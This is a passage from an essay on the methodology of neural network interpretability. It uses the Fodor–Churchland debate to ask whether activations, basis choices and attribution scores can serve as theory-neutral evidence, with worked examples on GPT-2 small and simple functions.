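Activations, like the sensations in Churchland's argument, are neither true nor false. Everyone who records the residual stream of GPT-2 small at a given position gets the same 768 numbers, but a list of numbers is not a claim. Researchers could also label the same vector in many different ways, much as Churchland's observers could judge the same sensation differently. If activations are neutral only because they are not claims, their neutrality does not help settle a dispute.

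Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an extreme case they call the "straightforward explanation", a complete trace of the network's computation on one input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. It is available for every network, and no theory about features gives a reason to reject it. But it is usually far too long and detailed to help anyone understand the network.

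One could reply that activations represent things and can therefore be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about some property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the activation misrepresent the property, for example by patching in a vector from another input so that the network treats the present input as having a property it lacks. However, researchers need several experiments and a theory of representation to show that an activation meets these conditions, so the claim that it represents something cannot be part of the neutral starting point.

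Fodor's own answer, that perceptual systems deliver judgements and not just raw sensations, is more useful. The equivalent for a network is a report about a vector, such as "this head's output raised the logit difference by 1.2 under this protocol". If the protocol replaces the head's output with an average and the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.3, the report is true. It would be false if the code had replaced the neighbouring head's output by mistake. The report also counts against any theory that implies this head should have lowered the logit difference in that setting, without classifying the head as a name mover or anything else.

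Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers cannot see them and have to posit them to explain the network's behaviour. On that comparison, "logit difference" is like Fodor's "red", and "deception feature" is like his "proton". The report needs the words "under this protocol" because without them it would be a claim about what the head does in general, and someone who had used a different replacement might have good reason to reject it.

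Churchland lists three ways in which a perceptual belief can fail to be neutral: through its causes, its meaning, and what it assumes to exist. He does not pursue the third, but it matters here because even a careful report about the logit difference depends on treating an attention head as a unit worth measuring. Williams and colleagues say that heads and neurons often do not match up neatly with functions. A researcher who thinks the real mechanism is spread over many heads can accept that the report is true and still think it irrelevant.

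Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and concluded that some of its neurons detect curves. Kästner and Crook describe a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond to a limited set of particular curved objects. Olah's team showed the network artificial images and found that changing the fill and colour did not affect the neurons' curve detection. People on both sides could accept those activations without first agreeing on a label, and the result favoured "curve detector", since real objects usually have a typical colour and texture. The team also set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm they had described, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. In both cases, the measurements were informative because someone had worked out where the rival descriptions would lead to different results.

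### Faithfulness and the choice of explanation

Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly describe explanations as theory-laden, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that all observations are theory-laden too, and that the interpreter's theory affects every stage of the work, from formulating the problem to interpreting the results. They also call explanations value-laden, because the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

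They nevertheless hold that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. An explanation in their sense is an algorithm detailed enough to predict an activation *s* at each layer *i*. If *x* is the activation that the network actually computes there, the explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

*s*(*i*) closely matches *x*(*i*), for every layer *i*.

This is a stricter requirement than producing the right outputs, because an algorithm could output "Mary" every time through steps that the network does not take.

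These two views are compatible if theory affects which explanations people look for and find helpful, while the comparison with *x* is the same for everyone. The measurements used in that comparison must be neutral between rival theories, but they can still rest on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think assumption-free measurements exist. The word "closely" is harder to make neutral. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that people also need a metric to define precision.

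People can agree on every error two explanations make and still rank the explanations differently, because they use different metrics. In an invented example, one explanation is off by 0.2 on each of 100 inputs, and another is exactly right on 99 of them and off by 10 on the last. The second has the smaller average error, 0.1 against 0.2, but its worst error is 50 times as large. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would have reason to prefer the first explanation, and an engineer who cares about typical performance might prefer the second.

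Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They adapt an argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that networks, likewise, could hardly predict new data so well unless their internal structure corresponded to something in the world. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They compare networks to living things, which biologists can study as organisms, organs or cells, with no single correct level. For them, a way of dividing up a network is a tool, chosen to suit the researcher's goals and judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

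Williams and colleagues have the stronger argument. A network's success suggests that it has captured some real structure, but it does not show that there is only one correct way to divide up the computation. Their pluralism still depends on shared measurements, because researchers have to measure something to tell whether a prediction came true or an intervention worked.

Kästner and Crook are more concerned about researchers relying on a single method. Techniques for visualising what a neuron responds to leave researchers many choices, which makes it easy for them to find what they expect, so Kästner and Crook recommend combining several sources of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly notes that different methods rest on different assumptions and produce different types of explanation. Combining methods helps most when they do not share the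 assumption in dispute. Two sparse autoencoders with different designs would both describe the days of the week in terms of directions, so their agreement would be little evidence that this is the right description.

Other recent work tries to make comparing explanations depend less on personal judgement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2026) argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations. They propose separate measures of an explanation's faithfulness and its complexity, and treat the search for a good explanation as an optimisation problem. Researchers who used such measures could tell whether they disagreed about how well an explanation fits or about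 how simple it should be. Most of the difficulty with plain recordings lies in how they support explanations, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that attention is shifting to this question from what researchers can observe inside a model.

### Two tests for a measurement

A measurement must meet two conditions before it can help settle a dispute about a network. The people who disagree must get the same number when they follow the same protocol, and the number must be relevant to their dispute without their having to assume that one side is right.

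A measurement usually fails the first test because the researcher left something out of the protocol. If Ines reports only that she ablated head 10.7, Ravi does not know whether she replaced its output with zeros or with an average, so he may get a different result when he repeats the experiment. Activations, attribution scores and intervention effects should all pass once researchers write down every choice.

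The second test depends on what the dispute is about. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that do some of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, distinguishes between information that researchers can read from activations and information that causes the model's behaviour. A probe that predicts whether a statement is true is good evidence in a dispute about whether that information is present, but using the probe's score to settle whether the model uses the information would assume the answer.

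An intervention can fail the second test too. Suppose Ines and Ravi replace the output of head 10.7 with its average over texts in which no word occurs twice. They then run the model on a sentence where it confidently predicts a new word, and the word's logit hardly changes. Ravi concludes that the head does nothing unless a word is about to be repeated. But Ines may think the head lowers confidence by adding much the same vector to the residual stream every time. If she is right, the average contains that vector too, so replacing the head's output would make little difference. They agree on the number, but it supports Ravi only if they assume that the average contains nothing that lowers the model's confidence, which is what they disagree about.

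## Recording an activation: the choice of hook point and basis

Recording an activation takes fewer decisions than computing an attribution score or patching a model, but the researcher still has to choose where in the computation to read and which axes to use when writing the activation as a list of numbers. Two people who choose differently will get different numbers from the same model and sentence, even if neither makes a mistake.

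### Hook points within one layer

Each attention head starts by computing three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. Its score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j* (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. These are the main places where a researcher can read during one layer of GPT-2 small:

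| Hook point | What it contains | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before attention | Everything that earlier parts have added | 768 |
| Query, key or value of one head | The head's own working vectors | 64 each |
| Attention scores of one head | Dot products of queries and keys | One per visible position |
| Attention pattern of one head | The scores after softmax | One per visible position |
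| Output of one head | What the head adds to the stream | 768 |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | The total so far | 768 |
| Neurons | The MLP's inner numbers, before or after the nonlinear function | 3,072 |
| Output of the MLP | What the MLP adds to the stream | 768 |
| Residual stream after the MLP | The new total | 768 |

"The activation of layer 6" can mean either the MLP's output or the residual stream after it. A probe that detects the name "Mary" in the residual stream may be detecting information that layer 1 added. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether layer 6 represents the name only because they recorded activations at different points.

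Neighbouring hook points can also retain different information. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to all of a head's scores has no effect on its attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100. Someone who records the scores will report a large difference between the two cases that is absent from the weights. This difference cannot affect the output, since later parts of the model receive the scores only through softmax.

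### Different graphs of the same computation

A circuit description also states which parts of a model pass information to which others. Researchers draw this as a graph, with parts as nodes and connections as edges. They can correctly draw the same model in more than one way, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three such ways.

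In the residual graph, each block reads the residual stream, adds its output and passes on the sum. The factorised graph replaces the stream with direct edges from each component to every later one, and a component's input is the sum of the vectors arriving along its edges. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads, receives one vector in the residual graph but 118 in the factorised graph, from the initial embedding and the 108 heads and 9 MLPs in earlier layers. The 118 vectors add up to the single one, so the model's output is the same.

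In the "treeified" graph, every path from input to output has its own branch. The factorised graph of GPT-2 small, with heads and MLPs as its parts, has 11,611 edges. A path through one layer can go through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it, which makes 26 options. Over 12 layers, that makes about 95 million billion paths, even without counting different positions in the text separately. Miller and colleagues note that this growth often makes experiments on the treeified graph impractical.

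Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the model. Miller and colleagues list circuits whose parts are whole layers, heads, neurons, subspaces or learned sparse features. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two made the same set of choices.

A researcher can derive any of these graphs from any other, so choosing one does not commit them to a false claim about the model, but it does limit which questions they can ask. In the factorised graph, they can ask how much head 9.9 receives directly from head 7.3, an S-Inhibition Head, whereas in the residual graph head 7.3's contribution has already merged into the total. Replacing a node is also a different intervention from replacing an edge, and has different effects.

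### Rotating the residual stream

After choosing a hook point, a researcher still needs a basis, the set of axes along which to write the vector as separate numbers. Most people use the one in the model file and may not notice that they have made a choice. The residual stream allows others because the model's parts read it and write to it through matrices. Let *h* be the stream at one position, written as a row of numbers, and *W* a matrix that reads it. Let *R* be a rotation, and *R*ᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If someone replaces *h* with *hR* and *W* with *R*ᵀ*W*, then

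(*hR*)(*R*ᵀ*W*) = *hW*,

so the part that reads the stream gets exactly what it got before. They must also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by *R*. As *ARO* (2026) notes, the embeddings, all the layers and the final matrix have to share the same rotation.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and a later part read it with weights (1, 1). The readout would be 3 + 4 = 7. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns *h* into about (−0.71, 4.95) and the weights into about (0, 1.41). The readout is now 0 × (−0.71) + 1.41 × 4.95, which is still 7 apart from rounding, and the length of *h* is still 5. But the first coordinate of *h* is now negative, so a report that both were positive would have described the axes as much as the network. The number of active coordinates also depends on the axes, since the same rotation turns (5, 0), which has one nonzero coordinate,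 into a vector with two.

Real transformers complicate this by normalising the stream before each block reads it. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(*h*) = *h* / √(average of the squared entries of *h*).

A rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, RMSNorm(*hR*) = RMSNorm(*h*)*R*. *GLF-Q* (2026) uses this to rotate image-processing transformers. However, models usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore first moves the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices.

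GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that with LayerNorm left as it is, one can reorder GPT-2's coordinates but cannot flip their signs independently, because flipping one sign changes the average. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) removes this restriction by rewriting the network. LayerNorm is equivalent to subtracting the average, applying RMSNorm, and then applying gains and offsets, and one can move the steps other than RMSNorm into adjacent matrices. The rewritten network uses plain RMSNorm, which allows any rotation. Which changes of basis GPT-2's residual stream allows therefore depends on whether the rewritten copy counts as the same network. For most purposes it does, because it gives the same output for every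 input.

Such copies are in practical use. QuaRot, a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, rotates the models to get rid of unusually large values. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, can absorb the gains and subtract the averages when it loads a model. Residual vectors recorded with that option have entries that average zero, unlike those recorded with the original weights. Two people who record the residual stream of GPT-2 small therefore get the same 768 numbers only if they load the weights in the same form, and the protocol needs to specify that form.

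The algebra also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can matter. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with the last two gives 0.6. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the effect of rounding by applying random rotations to a trained model of 200 million parameters. On average the rotations made its predictions slightly worse, but by much less than the difference between training runs with different random starting points. Rounding is therefore a poor reason to prefer one basis, though two researchers who want every digit to match would also need to agree on software, hardware and numerical precision.

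### Changing the basis inside an attention head

The matrix *W* in the formula for a head's output is really a product of two matrices. The first, *W*ᵥ, turns the residual stream into a value vector with 64 entries. The second, *W*ₒ, turns the weighted sum of those vectors back into 768 numbers. Any invertible 64-by-64 matrix *M* fits between them:

(*W*ᵥ*M*)(*M*⁻¹*W*ₒ) = *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ.

*M* can rescale or skew the value vectors as well as rotate them. If it multiplies every value vector by ten, the second matrix divides by ten to compensate. To see the effect of skewing, suppose a head's value vectors have two entries instead of 64, and the vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two directions are, is zero. An *M* that leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (1, 1) raises the similarity to 0.71.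 The head still writes the same output to the stream, so a researcher can't conclude from raw value vectors that the head treats two words as alike. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output identifies only the product of the two matrices.

Queries and keys have a similar freedom, since one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries and keys, restrict this freedom. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), value vectors in models with these embeddings are as free as before, and one can still scale up a head's queries and scale down its keys. This rescaling leaves the output unchanged but can change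 how heads rank by gradient size.

GPT-2 small has no rotary embeddings, so for each of its 144 heads, one can freely choose two invertible 64-by-64 matrices. Together these matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers, equal to about 1% of the model's parameter count, whose values are purely a matter of convention.

### Why neurons have a privileged basis

The neurons of an MLP are different because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (3, 4) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 4.95), into (0, 4.95). Rotating the axes back then gives (3.5, 3.5) instead of (3, 4).

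The readout with weights (1, 1) happens to be 7 with or without the rotation, because in rotated form its weight on the coordinate that ReLU changed is zero. But a readout with weights (1, 0) changes from 3 to 3.5. The rotation therefore changes the function the network computes, not just how it is written. This means neurons have a privileged basis, one that the network's operations single out.

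*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) states that any invertible change of basis inside an attention head can leave a standard transformer's function unchanged, whereas the neurons of an MLP can only be reordered. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the MLPs of Llama-style models also allow one of a neuron's two inputs to be scaled up if its output weights are scaled down to match. The axes stay fixed, but the units along them are arbitrary, so it means little that one neuron's activation reaches 8 and another's only 2.

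A privileged axis is not necessarily meaningful. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers, and those with the highest values along random directions in the same layer. Both kinds of set seemed to have recognisable themes, and the researchers concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents. This could be because meaning is not specially tied to neurons, or because people are good at finding a theme in any small set of pictures. We cannot tell which from the activations, because people judged the themes by eye.

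Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. A sparse autoencoder learns its own axes. If we rotate both the residual stream and the weights the autoencoder uses to read it, each learned feature keeps the same activation, just as the readout of 7 stayed the same.

### Axes that training leaves in the residual stream

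Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the stream had no privileged basis, one would expect a large signal to be spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller model of their own, whose stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of them went above 6 or below −6 at some point.

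Another test, which did not depend on a cut-off, used kurtosis, a measure of how prone a set of numbers is to extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a space with many dimensions are distributed almost like draws from a bell curve, so activations with no preferred axes should score about 3. The model's activations scored far higher, but after a random rotation they scored almost exactly 3, as the theory predicts. Although a score far above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, a score of 3 does not rule one out.

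LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that does not, but the extreme values remained. They then trained a model with one basis for the residual stream and another for the computation inside its layers. It performed just as well, and the extreme values appeared in the layers' basis but not in the stream's. When every read from and write to the stream had its own random rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared.

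That left Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training, as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider this proven. The follow-up paper *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why Adam depends on the axes and plain gradient descent does not. For a gradient of (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, in any basis. Adam scales the step for each coordinate by the recent gradients for that coordinate, so its first step is equally large along both axes, in the direction of (1, 1). In the basis rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (−0.71, 4.95) and Adam's first step is in the direction of (−1, 1). In the original axes, that direction is (0, 1), so the same training data would move the weights in a different direction.

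The extreme values are real, and anyone can measure them. In any basis, the activations are also unusually large along a particular direction. But that direction's alignment with a stored coordinate plays no role in what the trained model computes, since a rotation removes the alignment without affecting the output. A researcher would need the original axes to study how training shaped the model, but not to study how the finished model arrives at "Mary".

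### Quantities that rewriting leaves unchanged

One could reply that this freedom doesn't matter if researchers report only quantities that are the same in every basis. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes this approach to attention heads by working with combinations such as the product of a head's value and output matrices, which is the same whatever *M* is. Attention weights and logit differences are also unaffected, as are lengths and angles in the residual stream when the only change is a rotation. A single logit can change, because rewriting the final matrix can raise every logit by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

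This is a good reply in a dispute like the one between Ines and Ravi. They disagree about how head 10.7 changes the logits of new and repeated words relative to other words. Those changes are the same in every basis, and neither theory includes a claim about coordinates.

The idea that these quantities form a core that researchers must accept whatever their theory is harder to defend, because which quantities stay the same depends on which rewritings people allow. Rotation preserves the angle between two residual vectors, but skewing does not preserve the angle between two value vectors. The architecture settles both cases, and people with rival theories can check the algebra.

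Other exact rewritings change the parts themselves. Someone who suspects that head 10.7 does two separate jobs might split it into two narrower heads, each with the original attention pattern and 32 of the 64 value coordinates. Their outputs add up to the original head's output, so the model behaves exactly as before, but it now has 145 heads, and the choice of *M* determines how the output is divided between the two. The output of head 10.7 is therefore a shared observation only for people who treat the head as one part. If every network with the same outputs counted as a rewriting, only those outputs would be the same across all rewritings, and people who disagree about the mechanism usually agree about the outputs already.

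### Comparing the activation spaces of different networks

When two researchers study copies of one network written in different bases, a known matrix converts one researcher's activations into the other's. Separately trained networks come with no such matrix, and the fifth coordinate in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other. Fodor and Churchland's later dispute was about this problem, though they discussed it as a problem about meaning.

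Churchland held that a concept is a position in a space whose axes are the activity levels of neurons, and that similar concepts lie close together. In 1992 Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected that this allows comparison only between concepts in the same space. To compare two people's concepts, we would first have to know that their spaces have the same axes. If the axes stand for properties, we would have to know when two axes have the same meaning, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

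*De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a Portuguese study of the exchange, describes how Churchland conceded this point in 1998 and responded by no longer relying on the axes. In his revised account, a point's content depends on where it lies relative to the other points and on what in the world causes it. His example is a pair of networks that learn to sort photographs of faces into four families. Each network develops a typical point for each family, and the four points form the corners of a solid. The two solids can have the same shape even if they sit at different angles to the axes or the networks have different numbers of neurons.

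For solids that do not match exactly, Churchland proposed a measure of similarity. If *AB* is an edge of one solid and *A′B′* the corresponding edge of the other,

similarity = 1 − average of |*AB* − *A′B′*| / (*AB* + *A′B′*).

For a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another with sides of 3, 4 and 6, the fractions are 0, 0 and 1/11, so the similarity is 0.97.

His main evidence came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose fullest account appeared in 2000. In an earlier version, *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks the samples in four encodings, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. For each network, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of samples, almost 200,000 distances in all, and calculated how well the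 distances correlated between networks.

Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the correlations were above 0.8. This is less surprising for two of the three, because their distances correlated almost perfectly before any training. The third started at about 0.6, so its networks became more similar to the others than their inputs were. Networks trained on the fourth encoding, which was almost uncorrelated with the others, matched the other networks somewhat less well. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of inner units and again found similar arrangements.

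These comparisons do not depend on the axes, but the researcher must still choose a measure and decide whether overall size matters. If every distance in one network is twice the corresponding distance in another, Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is 1, while Churchland's formula gives 0.67.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that Churchland has confused neural spaces, whose axes are neurons, with semantic spaces, whose axes are properties such as hardness or weight. They do not challenge the correlations, but they argue that showing two neural spaces have the same shape does not show that the states in them mean the same thing. They add that even in a semantic space, a matching arrangement may not be enough to establish the same meaning. Suppose one person classifies rocks only by hardness, colour and weight. Another agrees on all three but also has an axis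 for how alive things are, and places rocks high on it. Fodor and Lepore doubt that these two have similar concepts of a rock, although the first person's space fits inside the second's.

Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, replies that meaning consists in the shape, and he drops the appeal to outside causes. Critics had complained that he could match the corners of two solids only because he already knew which family each corner stood for. He answers that an irregular solid can be laid exactly over its twin in only one way (allowing for flipping one into its mirror image), so the shapes alone determine which corners match. He admits that a symmetrical arrangement would have several equally good matches, but considers such symmetry extremely unlikely. It might be more likely in a language model. If a model represented the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, there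 would be 14 ways to match them with the same circle in another model, and the distances alone would not determine which point was Monday.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland answered the objection about networks with different structures, but a theory of meaning based on similarity still faces severe obstacles. The encyclopedia also describes a difficulty that Francisco Calvo Garzón raised in 2003. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their activations for "grandmother" would be far apart on any such similarity measure, although they seem to share the concept.

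The measurements are neutral in the sense Fodor defended in 1984, since he and Churchland could both accept a correlation of 0.87 and still disagree about whether it measured meaning. Such a correlation may not reveal a shared mechanism either. Neuroscientists compare brains with networks in the same way, calling it representational similarity analysis, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain some of its contradictory findings. For example, one network might tell dogs from aeroplanes by their fur and another by their shape. The distances in the two networks might match closely on ordinary photographs, where everything with fur is also dog-shaped, but the networks would respond differently to a toy aeroplane covered in fur.

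## Why attribution methods disagree and how the baseline changes the score

An attribution method is a formula that turns a network's outputs or gradients into one score for each input. Researchers can record activations directly because the network computes them, but they have to choose a method to calculate attribution scores. Methods often disagree, even about a function that fits on one line.

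### Four methods and one small function

Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ · *x*₂. It returns 6 for the inputs 2 and 3, and a researcher wants to know how much each input contributed.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that input increases slightly. With *x*₂ fixed at 3, the output rises by 3 for every unit added to *x*₁, so the gradient for *x*₁ is 3 and its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The score for *x*₂ is 3 × 2, also 6.

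Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a baseline value and records how much the output falls. If the baseline is zero, replacing either input lowers the output from 6 to 0, so each input again scores 6.

Shapley values come from game theory, where people use them to divide the proceeds of a joint project. The researcher sets every input to its baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is the average change it makes over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, whichever input is switched first adds nothing and the other adds 6, so each scores 3.

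Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which changes all the inputs together. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

The integral is the average gradient for input *i* along the line, and the formula multiplies it by that input's change from its baseline value. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

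From the baseline (0, 0), *x*₂ rises from 0 to 3, so the average gradient for *x*₁ is 1.5. Since *x*₁ moves by 2, its score is 3, and *x*₂ also scores 3. From the baseline (1, 0), the average gradient for *x*₁ is still 1.5, but *x*₁ moves by only 1, so its score is 1.5. The average gradient for *x*₂ is now also 1.5, and *x*₂ moves by 3, so its score is 4.5.

| Method | Baseline | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ | Sum |
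|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None stated | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline where the output is close to zero. This advice does not settle the choice here, because the function is exactly zero at both baselines. It is also zero at (2, 0), which gives scores of 0 and 6, and at (0, 3), which gives 6 and 0. A researcher can divide the 6 in any proportion by choosing among the points where the function is zero.

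### Why another look at the network does not help

Suppose Ines says that *x*₁ contributed 3 and Ravi says that it contributed 1.5. They both know the function completely and agree on its output and gradient at every point. Running it on more inputs would not settle their disagreement, because observation can settle a dispute in the way Fodor hoped only if the two sides predict different results.

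Researchers could instead try to agree on principles that attribution methods should satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because they couldn't think of an experimental test that would distinguish errors in the method from errors in the network. One of their axioms, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradients violate this axiom. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives *x* a score of 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives *x* a score of 1.

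Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Integrated gradients satisfies it, so it would give the input words the same scores in GPT-2 small and in a copy with a rotated residual stream. The axiom doesn't settle the dispute between Ines and Ravi, because they are using the same copy of the model.

The axioms rule out some methods, but every method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfies them, along with completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight path, which integrated gradients uses, because it always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values also treat such inputs alike, by averaging over several paths, but the two methods can give different scores. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), and the input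 is (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 1 and *x*₂ a score of 0, because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and offer repaired sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Someone who accepts one of these sets has a reason to use the method but still has to choose a baseline, because the axioms apply to any baseline.

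### Choosing a baseline for images

Most early work on attribution concerned image classifiers, where the usual baseline was a black image. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined this choice with Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black image however the network uses it. The black parts of a killer whale therefore appear unimportant. Their paper gives a medical example of the same problem. If the baseline for blood sugar is zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets a score of zero for that feature, although the level would be fatal.

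Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines, which represent missing pixels in different ways. A blurred copy of the photograph removes fine detail, so it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise treats each pixel as independent of those around it. Averaging the scores over many baselines taken from the training photographs is another option, but it still requires choosing a collection of baselines.

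The researchers tested which baseline worked best by ranking the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by score, removing the top-ranked pixels, and measuring how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Baselines of uniform noise or training images did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test can favour a baseline that resembles the way it removes pixels. In another version, they removed a box around the centre of the high-scoring region, and every baseline did only slightly better than random scores. They found no best baseline, and they stress that nobody has a correct set of scores to compare with.

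Researchers can check some claims about what a network uses by changing its input. Sturmfels and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of one corner gave away the answer. An edge detector highlighted the outline of the digit, which looked like a sensible explanation. Integrated gradients averaged over training images highlighted the corner. The researchers removed the corner from the test images and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. This test could decide between the two maps because they suggested different results from removing the corner.

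### How practitioners choose between conflicting scores

People who use attribution methods at work often see them disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree when they picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

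Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were integrated gradients; gradient times input; plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for less than a tenth of the top 11 ranks. Agreement also depended on whether the methods ranked patches of an image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large patches similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave almost unrelated rankings of single pixels (0.001).

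In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether a defendant would get a high risk score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third appealed to intuition. One participant rejected an explanation because it seemed unlikely that every feature had counted towards the prediction. Fourteen people said they met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

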